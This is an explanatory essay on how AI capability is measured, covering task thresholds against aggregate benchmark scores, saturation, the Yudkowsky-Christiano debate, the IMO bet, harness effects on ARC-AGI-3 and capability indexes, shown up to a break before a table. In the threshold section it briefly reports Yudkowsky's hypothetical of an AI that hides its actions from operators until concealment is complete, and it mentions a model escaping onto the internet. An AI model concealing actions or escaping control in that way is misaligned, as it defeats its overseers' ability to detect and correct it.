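# Task Thresholds and Aggregate Benchmark Scores as Measures of AI Capability

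## How AI models are scored on tasks and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run each new model on a range of benchmarks and publish the results. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 official reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025.

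Some people think a model's capability matters only where it crosses a task threshold, the level of performance on a task at which a model becomes usable, or dangerous, for a stated purpose. Others think each task tests only a narrow part of capability, so an aggregate score, which combines results from many tasks or benchmarks into one number, gives a fairer picture. Sceptics of both views doubt that any single number is enough. All three groups rely on the same arithmetic, which starts with scoring a model's answer to a single question.

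### Scoring one answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tester can therefore grade either the finished answer or the probabilities the model assigned.

Exact match is a scoring rule that gives full credit for a wholly correct answer and none otherwise. If the question is 100 plus 278 and the model answers 376, it gets zero, the same as if it had answered −9.34. Multiple-choice questions are usually scored just as strictly, with one point if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and zero otherwise.

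A partial-credit metric scores an answer by how close it is to correct, or by the probability the model gave the right answer. For example, a metric that counts wrong digits treats a number with one wrong digit as nearly correct. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses a similar measure, token edit distance, which is roughly the number of wrong tokens in the answer. It also uses the Brier score, which for a question with two possible outcomes is the squared difference between the outcome and the probability the model gave it. Suppose one model gives the right option a probability of 0.49 and a slightly better model gives it 0.51. The Brier score moves from 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better), while the multiple-choice grade goes from zero to full marks.

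The probability a model assigns to the correct answer can also show partial knowledge that right-or-wrong scoring misses. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes asking models of different sizes to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave the correct names almost no probability. Larger models recognized that the question called for a president but put most of their probability on George Washington both times, and only the largest models got both right. Exact-match scoring would give the middle group no credit for the second president.

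Whether to give partial credit or count only fully correct answers depends on what the score is for. Jason Wei, a researcher who compiled a list of abilities that seem to appear suddenly, has argued that only the right answer matters for tasks like arithmetic, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* A customer whose invoice has the wrong total would surely agree. Partial credit is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model is getting closer to adding correctly.

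### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a widely used measure that requires no test questions. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and only afterwards train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text before that later training, so lower is better.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's loss is calculated. The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 yields a loss of 0.69, 0.1 yields 2.30, and 1 yields zero. The loss for a whole text is the average across its tokens. Some researchers instead report perplexity, the exponential of that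 average.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed that developers use perplexity, which is calculated from loss, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the idea but objected that perplexity leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining. He added that it depends on how a developer splits text into tokens and what data it uses, so figures from two companies are hard to compare. Raschka adds that loss does not measure success at tasks, though he finds it striking how well it tracks the performance people perceive in use.

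### From answers to an aggregate score

A task score is normally the average of the scores on the task's questions. A model that guesses on four-option questions will get about 25%, so 40% on such a task is a weaker result than 40% on one that requires written answers. The score also depends partly on chance in which questions the test includes. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* questions right, the standard error of that share is about √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For 80 correct answers out of 100, that is four percentage points, so a two-point lead on such a test is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

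The simplest aggregate is the average of the task scores. The Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark (MMLU), for example, combines 57 tests on subjects that include mathematics, history and law (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*). The choice of average can change the overall score considerably. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports a harmonic mean of 9.8% for the best general-purpose model on its 23 reasoning tasks. The harmonic mean divides the number of tasks by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores, so a very low score on any task lowers it sharply. The paper also reports 23.9% as the best accuracy for a general-purpose model.

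Capability indexes, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, are more elaborate aggregates that use a statistical model to place AI models and benchmarks on one scale.

### Saturation

A benchmark becomes saturated when leading models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. MMLU is the standard example. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces MMLU scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the highest legitimate score near 93%, and AI companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU results.

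Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, since the models may all be stuck at a low level. They computed an index from the gap between the first- and fifth-placed models, relative to the expected noise, and found 29 of 60 benchmarks highly or very highly saturated. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but the evidence for this is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

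A saturated benchmark is no longer useful for ranking models, but saturation may mark the point at which the technology became useful to people who want the task done. Akhtar and colleagues say that convergence near the ceiling of a valid test can mean that models have mastered the task.

Models with equal scores can also differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI judges compared transcripts of different models, using only questions that each model had answered correctly. The researchers used those comparisons to predict how the models would do on harder questions. Their predictions had about a fifth of the error of a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the previous generation. However, judges from late 2024 underestimated the first models trained to reason at length, which arrived in early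 2025.

### BIG-bench and the start of the dispute

The debate over task thresholds and aggregate scores took shape around the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench), a collection of 204 tasks released in 2022 with contributions from some 450 researchers. The tasks included three-digit addition, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and transliterating from the phonetic alphabet. Quanta Magazine reports that performance on most tasks improved smoothly as models grew, while on others it stayed near zero and then jumped. The variety of scoring rules also mattered. Schaeffer and colleagues count 39 preferred metrics across the benchmark.

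Researchers soon selected 23 tasks from BIG-Bench to form a smaller benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they excluded every task on which the best model already beat the average human rater and every task that used neither multiple choice nor exact match. BIG-Bench Hard, which became a common measure of general reasoning, therefore contained only tasks with all-or-nothing scoring.

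By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of its 23 tasks with a more difficult one. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless list BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated, probably because of their method. Their index depends on the spread among the top five models on a public leaderboard, so a benchmark with very high scores can still count as unsaturated. They also concede that many leaderboards omit the newest models.

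The dispute over sudden jumps in ability grew out of surprise at GPT-3 and developed between 2021 and 2023. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had reported in 2020 that the largest version of GPT-3 did arithmetic that the next largest mostly failed. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that overall loss falls predictably as models grow, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases and called the pattern emergence, meaning that larger models have an ability that smaller models of the same kind seemed to lack. Schaeffer and colleagues responded in 2023 that the jumps came mainly from the scoring rules.

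### The dispute in one example

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Two models attempt the same two tasks, and people would hand a task over to a model only if it scored above 80 on that task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average | Tasks above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 1 |
| Model B | 66 | 66 | 66 | 0 |

Model B has the higher average, 66 against 65, but model A can do one of the two jobs and model B can do neither. Someone who cares about thresholds would say the average ranks the models in the wrong order. A defender of aggregates would reply that two tasks are a tiny sample of what models might be asked to do, and that A's 90 may reflect a narrow skill. A sceptic would rather publish A's 90 and 40 separately than combine them.

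Small changes to the scoring change the result. If the threshold is lowered to 60, B can do both jobs, while A can still do only one. If the harmonic mean is used, A's score drops to about 55 while B's stays at 66, so B's lead grows from one point to more than ten.

If each task has 100 questions, the standard error on the difference between the two averages is over four points, so B's one-point lead is not evidence that B is better. A's score of 90 has a standard error of three points and is well above the threshold. If A had scored 82, the conclusion that it can do the job would also have been uncertain.

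### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same scores to answer different questions: what a model can do, how fast models are improving, and what benefits or harms result.

A list of task scores can only show some of what a particular model can do at a given time, because nobody has tested every task. Ganguli and colleagues point out that people may not discover an ability, or a whole area of competence, until someone happens to supply the input that brings it out.

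Measuring how fast AI models improve requires a scale that stays fixed while the models change, and different scales can give very different rates. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated chance of success. Lee gives METR's figures as four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Mowshowitz observes, however, that OpenAI's loss data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and attributes most of the progress of those years to training after the pretraining stage. (OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens in that period, which may have distorted the comparison.) Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times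 faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found none on one of its four measures, an index of coding tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

How useful or harmful a model is depends as much on the circumstances of its use as on the model itself. The threshold of 80 in the example came from the job, and a different employer with someone available to check the output might accept 60. Benchmark tasks also tend to be self-contained and easy to mark, whereas office work, as Lee notes, often overlaps with other tasks and involves other people, and sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing. People also use products in ways their makers didn't intend. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but Ganguli and colleagues recount that players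 found they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs.

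## The case that only crossing task thresholds matters

In September 2021 two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, argued in an online chat about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected gradual change, with weaker systems reshaping the economy well before the most powerful ones arrived, while Yudkowsky expected little visible change and then a very abrupt one. The comments under the published transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), include a forceful early statement of the view that what matters is crossing thresholds.

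### The 2021 exchange

A commenter, Matthew Barnett, had plotted the performance of successive language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard body of text for testing how well a model predicts the next word. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but Barnett estimated its lead at one or two years of ordinary progress and did not find that very impressive. He suggested that GPT-3 had attracted so much attention because OpenAI was good at marketing, though he later retracted the word "marketing".

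The writer known as Gwern replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its Penn Treebank score. Researchers can express that score in bits per character, a measure closely related to pretraining loss, where lower is better. Gwern saw nothing in the numbers to explain why a model should be useful at 0.80, largely useless at 0.90 and a "laughable toy" at 0.95. Gwern then imagined asking a forecaster who has only the curve at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet. Gwern also asked when models will solve Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and how low the score must go before selling access to the model can support a multi-billion-dollar company. The imagined forecaster could extend the curve but could not answer any of these questions.

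Yudkowsky agreed. He compared the gradualist argument to a shell game, in which someone points to a smooth trend in one quantity and then tells people to expect smoothness in another. He wrote that people care about milestones, such as when humans will land on the moon, and a graph of brain size over the last million years won't give them the date. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the point in his summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about progress on a benchmark, while going from 66 to 200, at the same rate of improvement, changes all of society.

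Christiano thought the spikes Gwern described were basically measurement artifacts, a position that Schaeffer and colleagues argued in detail two years later. Barnett objected that anyone who searches past data for jumps will find quite a few. He also found it a bit suspicious that the things that changed suddenly were so hard to measure, while those that changed smoothly were so easy. Edouard Harris, another commenter, answered that arithmetic ability appears suddenly and is easy to measure. Harris said that abilities rise along S-shaped curves, but developers enlarge their models in big steps, so one step can take an ability from the bottom of its curve to halfway up. He added that predicting a model's abilities from its size would be enormously valuable, so if nobody had done it, it was probably too hard.

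Yudkowsky admitted that the right milestone is much harder to pick in advance than to recognize afterwards. But gradualists can benefit from hindsight too. In the conversation with Christiano, he guaranteed that however suddenly powerful AI arrives, someone will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. He noted that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, there was a reactor that was almost critical. A curve or threshold chosen after the event is not a prediction, so either side earns credit only for what it names beforehand.

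### The argument in steps

Gwern and Yudkowsky were writing comments and did not lay out a formal argument, but what they wrote amounts to this:

1. People want AI, or fear it, because of particular things it might do, such as translating a contract or breaking into a computer network.
2. For each of those things there is a level of performance below which a model makes little difference and above which it is useful or dangerous.
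3. An improvement therefore has no practical importance unless it takes a model past one of those levels.
4. Smooth measures, such as pretraining loss or an average over many tasks, do not show where the levels are.
5. So the way to judge a model's capability is to ask which thresholds it has crossed, and a smooth measure is no substitute.

The strong form of the claim is that only thresholds matter, for every task and purpose. It requires the second premise to hold for everything people care about, and the fourth premise to hold however much researchers learn. The weak form is that thresholds matter for some purposes. It requires the second premise to hold only for some tasks, and the gradualists in the thread accepted that it does. Barnett wrote that steady progress on many measures will naturally produce some jumps from zero to one, and that he didn't think anyone on Christiano's side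 disagreed.

One commenter used the board game Go to describe what it would take for the fourth premise to fail. Go programs have Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses. If the ratings rise along a straight line, extending that line to the level of human professionals gives a forecast of when programs will start beating them. Nobody could make the same kind of forecast for language models, because nobody knew what Penn Treebank score made a model commercially viable. Gwern also treated Go as a special case, because the goal in Go is to win games, whereas only information theorists care about perplexity for its own sake.

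Another commenter argued that a smooth trend is worth knowing about even without a horizontal line to mark a threshold. People could not tell from the steady increase in transistors per chip when the iPhone would appear, but they could tell that computing would go on producing surprises of that size, which is useful to anyone planning a decade ahead. The strong form of the claim that only thresholds matter excludes this kind of knowledge.

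Barnett also doubted that crossing a threshold means much. He said that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue at some point, and he expected OpenAI's revenue from GPT-3 to grow smoothly after that. The commenter who had brought up Go agreed about the revenue, but thought people learn more about a trend's causes from its start and end than from the smooth stretch between them. A graph of the economic value of horses, for example, would be mostly smooth, but to understand it one would need to know about domestication, stirrups and the car.

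### When only the right answer will do

The second premise is most convincing for tasks with a single right answer. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) defended exact-match scoring with the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants only 38. Wei thought that partial credit for 37 would not help test whether the model can add, and that any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary.

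An example shows why he calls such rules arbitrary. If the correct answer is 38, a model that answers 40 is much closer numerically than one that answers 48, but 48 has only one wrong digit and 40 has two. A researcher could rank either model higher by choosing the metric.

Wei's other reason is that researchers try to raise the scores they report, so a benchmark influences what they build. If near misses earn credit, some effort will go into producing better near misses. (He also gives examples of abilities that jump even under partial-credit metrics.)

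Wei wrote that a smooth measure would be very significant if it allowed researchers to predict exact-match performance, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of this. He pointed out that developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power, while some abilities were unpredictable even from models trained with half.

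Many of the tasks people give language models are less like arithmetic, in that an almost-right answer can still help. Alexander mentions researchers who program faster with Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. He reads Christiano as saying that AI will gradually reduce the human labor needed for each research breakthrough, and that the final step from a tiny amount of labor to none will make little difference. Alexander rejects the objection that an AI must be able to do all of groundbreaking research before it can do most of it. He argues that there are probably laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems.

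The threshold view partly survives this objection. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes and checking a model's attempt takes 15. If the attempt is wrong, the person does the job from scratch. When the model succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time is 15 + 60(1 − *p*) minutes, which is less than an hour only if *p* is above 25%. Using a model that succeeds 20% of the time therefore takes longer, on average, than doing the job without it. Above the 25% threshold, though, every improvement saves more time. The model saves 15 minutes on average at 50% and 39 minutes at 90%, a difference that is lost if we record only whether the model crossed the threshold.

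If checking a model's work takes as long as doing the job, the model saves no time until people trust it enough to stop checking. In that case, the view that only crossing task thresholds matters is close to right.

### Abrupt results from a smooth quantity

Yudkowsky returned to thresholds in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, which argues that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the book's online supplement, acknowledges that some measures of AI progress, including METR's time horizon, look smooth, but argues that a smooth rise can still have abrupt results.

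Its main example is nuclear fission. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a chain reaction leads to. Adding uranium raises this factor smoothly, but the reaction dies out if the factor is below one and runs away if it is above one. Yudkowsky had used the same example in 2021, with factors of 0.999 and 1.001. Starting from a million neutrons, 10,000 generations leave about 45 neutrons with the first factor and about 22 billion with the second.

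One commenter in 2021 thought this was a poor analogy, because a chain reaction involves two quantities, the amount of uranium and the number of neutrons, and only the number of neutrons grows out of control. For the analogy to work, something in AI must multiply as neutrons do. The supplement suggests one candidate, AIs that build smarter AIs, which build still smarter ones. A model that becomes good enough to prepare invoices doesn't start any such process. The fission example is therefore a reason to expect a threshold for self-improving AI, but it has little bearing on thresholds for ordinary work, which depend on what the user needs.

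The supplement also compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are three or four times larger and otherwise very similar, yet only humans have been to the moon. Christiano's answer, as Alexander reports it, is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so it could easily have left large, easy improvements unmade. AI companies want their products to be useful and will make any easy improvement they find, so usefulness should grow more steadily. This led Alexander to think that the chimpanzee example deserves little weight.

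Yudkowsky replied that in business and technology, a product with 95% of the ideas often has far less than 10% of the impact. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His example from AI was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes. This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim, since only one of the two systems met users' standard. It is much weaker evidence that AI in general advances this way, because Yudkowsky picked the examples knowing how they turned out.

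The supplement concedes that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. Reaching the next one might take a model three or four times larger, or it might take a new design and a decade of research. The supplement also says that the book's main argument doesn't depend on thresholds, only on AIs improving, quickly or slowly, until they surpass humans. It treats the possibility of thresholds as a reason to act soon. This is a much weaker position than the strong form, in which improvement between thresholds doesn't matter.

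### Kinds of threshold

People who talk about thresholds have several different things in mind.

| Kind of threshold | A model crosses it when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | its answer is wholly right | answering 38 to 15 + 23 |
| Reliability | it is right often enough for people to depend on it | adding up a year of invoices without a slip |
| Cost | it does a job for less than a human worker, including the cost of checking | translating manuals more cheaply than a translator |
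| Expert parity | it performs as well as specialists | beating professional Go players |
| Harm | it can cause a stated kind of damage | breaking into a company's network |

A model can cross one task threshold and be far from another. GPT-4 passed the US bar exam for new lawyers, but *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* argues that it did so by drawing on a massive amount of training text. The model still lacked abilities that a practicing lawyer needs, such as memory, reliable extended reasoning and sticking to known facts. The essay recommends defining milestones by real tasks with economic consequences, because a model can often pass an easily marked test without having the broader skill.

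Harm thresholds can be far lower than reliability thresholds. No bookkeeper would use a model that succeeds one time in ten, but an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts at that success rate has an 88% chance of getting in at least once. Other harms may require near-perfect performance. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that wants to act against its operators' wishes would wait if it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, because it would probably get caught, but would act if it could hide everything. Its operators would see no gradual increase in bad behavior as its ability to hide improved between those two levels.

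Crossing a technical threshold can also have no practical effect. Yudkowsky saw little point in an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, since design time was no longer the main cause of delay in vaccines. Predicting practical results therefore requires knowing what other obstacles remain, which test scores don't measure.

Critics can object that where to put a threshold is a choice, as with the pass marks of 80 and 60 in the earlier example of two models. Defenders can reply that the threshold's purpose often determines where it goes. In the checking example, the 25% figure followed from how long the job and the check took. This reply doesn't work for exam grades and medals, whose cut-offs were chosen for ranking people, and the one milestone on which Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to bet was a medal.

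### A bet on a milestone

Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to commit to predictions. He offered to forecast jobs, revenue or any current benchmark, and asked Yudkowsky to propose other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones. "If you can't propose anything, I'm skeptical," Christiano wrote. Barnett likewise asked Yudkowsky to name a jump, define it precisely and offer a bet. As an example of the kind of forecast he meant, Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year, and that most of its growth would come in years when its value less than tripled.

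Yudkowsky answered that he found most of the future hard to predict, and that anyone who thought it more orderly should publish forecasts and take the credit. When pressed, he guessed that a model the size of GPT-3 could translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker if developers worked out how to train it, but he would not say when. He also said that both men extrapolated straight lines in the short run, so their forecasts would mostly agree until very late. That may well be true, but it means ordinary events can hardly count against his view.

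Yudkowsky and Christiano did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. A gold medal usually requires five complete solutions. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of gold by the end of 2025, while Christiano first gave less than 4%. After going through ten past contests, Christiano judged that a very good theorem-proving program could have won gold in some years but probably not in others, depending on the problems. He raised his estimate to 8%, but gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in a contest.

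Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credibility, because his probability was twice Christiano's and a factor of two is one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about 0.13 bits, because the 92% he gave that outcome was about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

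In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI said the model worked under the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet (reproduced in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google also announced a gold-level result. Both companies' models solved the same five problems, just enough for gold.

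Yudkowsky had made the better forecast, but the result showed little about how far AI had advanced. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that a gold medal could mean very different things depending on the problems. Afterward, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. If one of the five had been as hard as the sixth, the same models would probably have missed gold, and Christiano would have gained his 0.13 bits.

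## The case that aggregate scores give the fairer picture

The 2025 Olympiad result depended on which six problems the organizers chose. People who prefer aggregate scores think any single test has this weakness to some degree. Chance affects which questions it includes, and its format may suit one model better than another. Before long, the best models all score near the top, and the test no longer distinguishes them. People also use models for many tasks that nobody tests. Those who favor aggregates consider a score that combines many varied benchmarks fairer because each benchmark's peculiarities count for less in the total.

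### One task is a small sample

Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of all the questions a tester might ask about contract law. On a test with 50 of those questions, its score has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so one tester might well report 54% and another 66%. If testers give a 50-question test in each of 40 subjects, and the model's true rate is 60% in every subject, the standard error of its average score is seven points divided by the square root of 40, or about 1.1 points.

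Chance also makes it harder to tell whether a model has crossed a task threshold. A model with a true success rate of 78% will reach an 80% threshold on over 40% of 50-question tests.

Averaging is especially useful for comparing two similar models. One model might be three points better than another on average, with a lead that varies across tasks with a standard deviation of ten points. With 50 questions per task and success rates near 60%, the better model will score higher on a randomly chosen task only about 58% of the time. Its average over 40 tasks will be higher about 91% of the time.

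These figures assume that errors on different tasks are independent, and that testers chose the tasks at random from everything people want done. Neither is quite true of real benchmarks. If ten of the 40 tests cover similar mathematics, they provide less evidence than ten unrelated tests would. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a capability index from 38 benchmarks, a selection they think probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. They add that benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful tasks. Adding more tests of the same kind would make the average more precise without making the tests more representative of those tasks.

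### Predicting progress one task at a time

A 2022 forum post tried to predict AI progress separately for each task, using results from DeepMind's Gopher family of language models. It compared models with about 400 million, seven billion and 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks that improved most between the smallest model and the middle one did not tend to be those that improved most between the middle one and the largest. The correlation between the two gains was about zero for the BIG-bench tasks and for the MMLU tasks.

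A commenter replied that comparisons like this mostly show noise. The same models would get different scores on a new set of questions for the same task, and retraining a model from a different random start would also change its scores. Percentages also make differences between models look smaller near 0% and 100%. The post compared 62 tasks, but all the results came from the same few models, so the commenter thought they were closer to one observation than to 62. The commenter recommended plotting loss for many models of very different sizes, or performance across many tasks.

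Across tasks, the gain from the first model to the middle one had zero correlation with the gain from the middle model to the last. Noise alone should have made this correlation negative. If the middle model happens to score five points too high on a task, the first gain looks five points too large and the second five points too small. If the three scores contained only noise of equal size, the correlation would be −0.5. A simulation confirmed that noise pushes the correlation below zero. The correlation remained zero after converting the percentages to log-odds, which undoes the compression of scores near 0% and 100%.

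However, a zero correlation doesn't rule out a pattern. If some tasks improve faster than others at every step, that raises the correlation, while noise lowers it. The two effects cancel when the real differences between tasks have the same variance as the noise in a single score. This happening on both benchmarks would be something of a coincidence, so the commenter's explanation is plausible but not proven. Another commenter looked at results for PaLM, a family of Google models, and thought the gains there were positively correlated.

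Either explanation gives some support to people who prefer aggregates. If the gains on single tasks are mostly noise, averaging removes much of it, and if they are truly erratic, no single task is a good guide to how fast models are improving. But truly erratic gains also support the case for task thresholds, because a smooth average would then be little use for predicting when models will be able to do a particular job.

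### How the set-up changes the score

Testers run a model inside software, often called a harness, that passes it the questions and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example of how much the harness matters. In this benchmark, a model must learn to play simple games without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists a November 17, 2026 score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in its *Results*. Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that the strongest version, GPT-6.2 Astra, got that score with software adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. The choice of software also changes which model ranks first.

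| Model | Score in ARC Prize's results | Score with the standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two set-ups using GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra. With the standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long. When ARC Prize varied how much reasoning GPT-6 Astra could do, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard software and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted software.

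OpenAI had already found a similar effect in its own tests. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software and 38.3% with two settings turned on. Without those settings, the model lost its private reasoning after every action, and it lost the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of the later model found a larger gap in percentage points.

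The set-up can also distort comparisons over time. ARC Prize's results show GPT-5.6 scoring 7.8% in July 2026 and GPT-6 scoring 99.9% in September, a rise of 92 points in two months. But only the July score came from the standard software, on which GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7%, so the like-for-like rise was about 55 points, which is still very large. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize called the model a major advance but did not claim that it was AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

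The standard software shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted software shows how well each model does with the features its developer built for it. The adapted software's results matter more to a business that plans to use those features.

An aggregate reduces this problem only if the set-up helps a model on some benchmarks and hurts it on others. Suppose the choice of software typically moves a score by 15 points in either direction. If the direction varies at random across benchmarks, the effect on an average of 40 benchmarks is about 2.4 points. But if a developer finds the most favorable settings for every benchmark, the errors all raise the scores, and averaging doesn't remove them.

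### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Like saturation, scores of zero hide differences between models, since a bad model and an extremely bad one both get zero. Models improve quickly, so they don't spend long between zero and saturation. Epoch AI calls even the best benchmarks "narrow glimpses" of what AI can do.

ARC Prize's three benchmarks show both problems. Ten entries in ARC Prize's results score exactly 98.5% on the oldest benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. Two of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2, are listed at 35% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. But ARC-AGI-3 barely separates weaker models. Grok 4.5, Mercury 3 Preview and Muse Spark Open all score below 1% on it, although their ARC-AGI-2 scores run from 52.6% to 61.8%. Comparing all of these models requires more than one of the tests.

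A measure that combines many tasks can have the same problem if too few of them are hard enough. METR's time horizon comes from a collection of programming tasks, the longest of which take people about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and METR estimated its time horizon at around 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 hours or 20 hours. The easy tasks didn't help narrow the estimate, because a model with a time horizon of 8 hours and one with a time horizon of 20 hours would both complete them.

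### Tasks that nobody tests

Someone who wants a model only to prepare invoices can test it on invoices, but a company that gives a chatbot to 5,000 employees can't list everything they will ask it to do, and many of those requests will have no benchmark. If the abilities behind the tested tasks also help with untested ones, it is more sensible for the company to choose a model by its average score over many tasks than by its score on one familiar task, such as writing code.

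Much of the argument depends on that "if." Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test, which is meant to measure a broad capability useful for many tasks. Whether AI models have such a capability is an empirical question, and correlations between benchmarks are the main evidence. The average could also mislead the company if its employees mostly want help with things unlike any benchmark, such as settling a disagreement between two departments.

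### How a capability index works

A simple average has a practical problem. Testers rarely run every model on every benchmark, and a model that took only easy tests would get a flattering average. Ho and colleagues, a group from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, deal with this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark together with the capability of each model. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its published index, the ECI. Their formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

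score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

- *C* is the model's capability, one number that stays the same for every benchmark.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as *C*.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100% and gives the logistic curve its S shape.

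When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, *C* − *D* is zero and the formula gives a score of 50%. The table below shows the predicted scores for two models on three benchmarks, each with a slope of 1.

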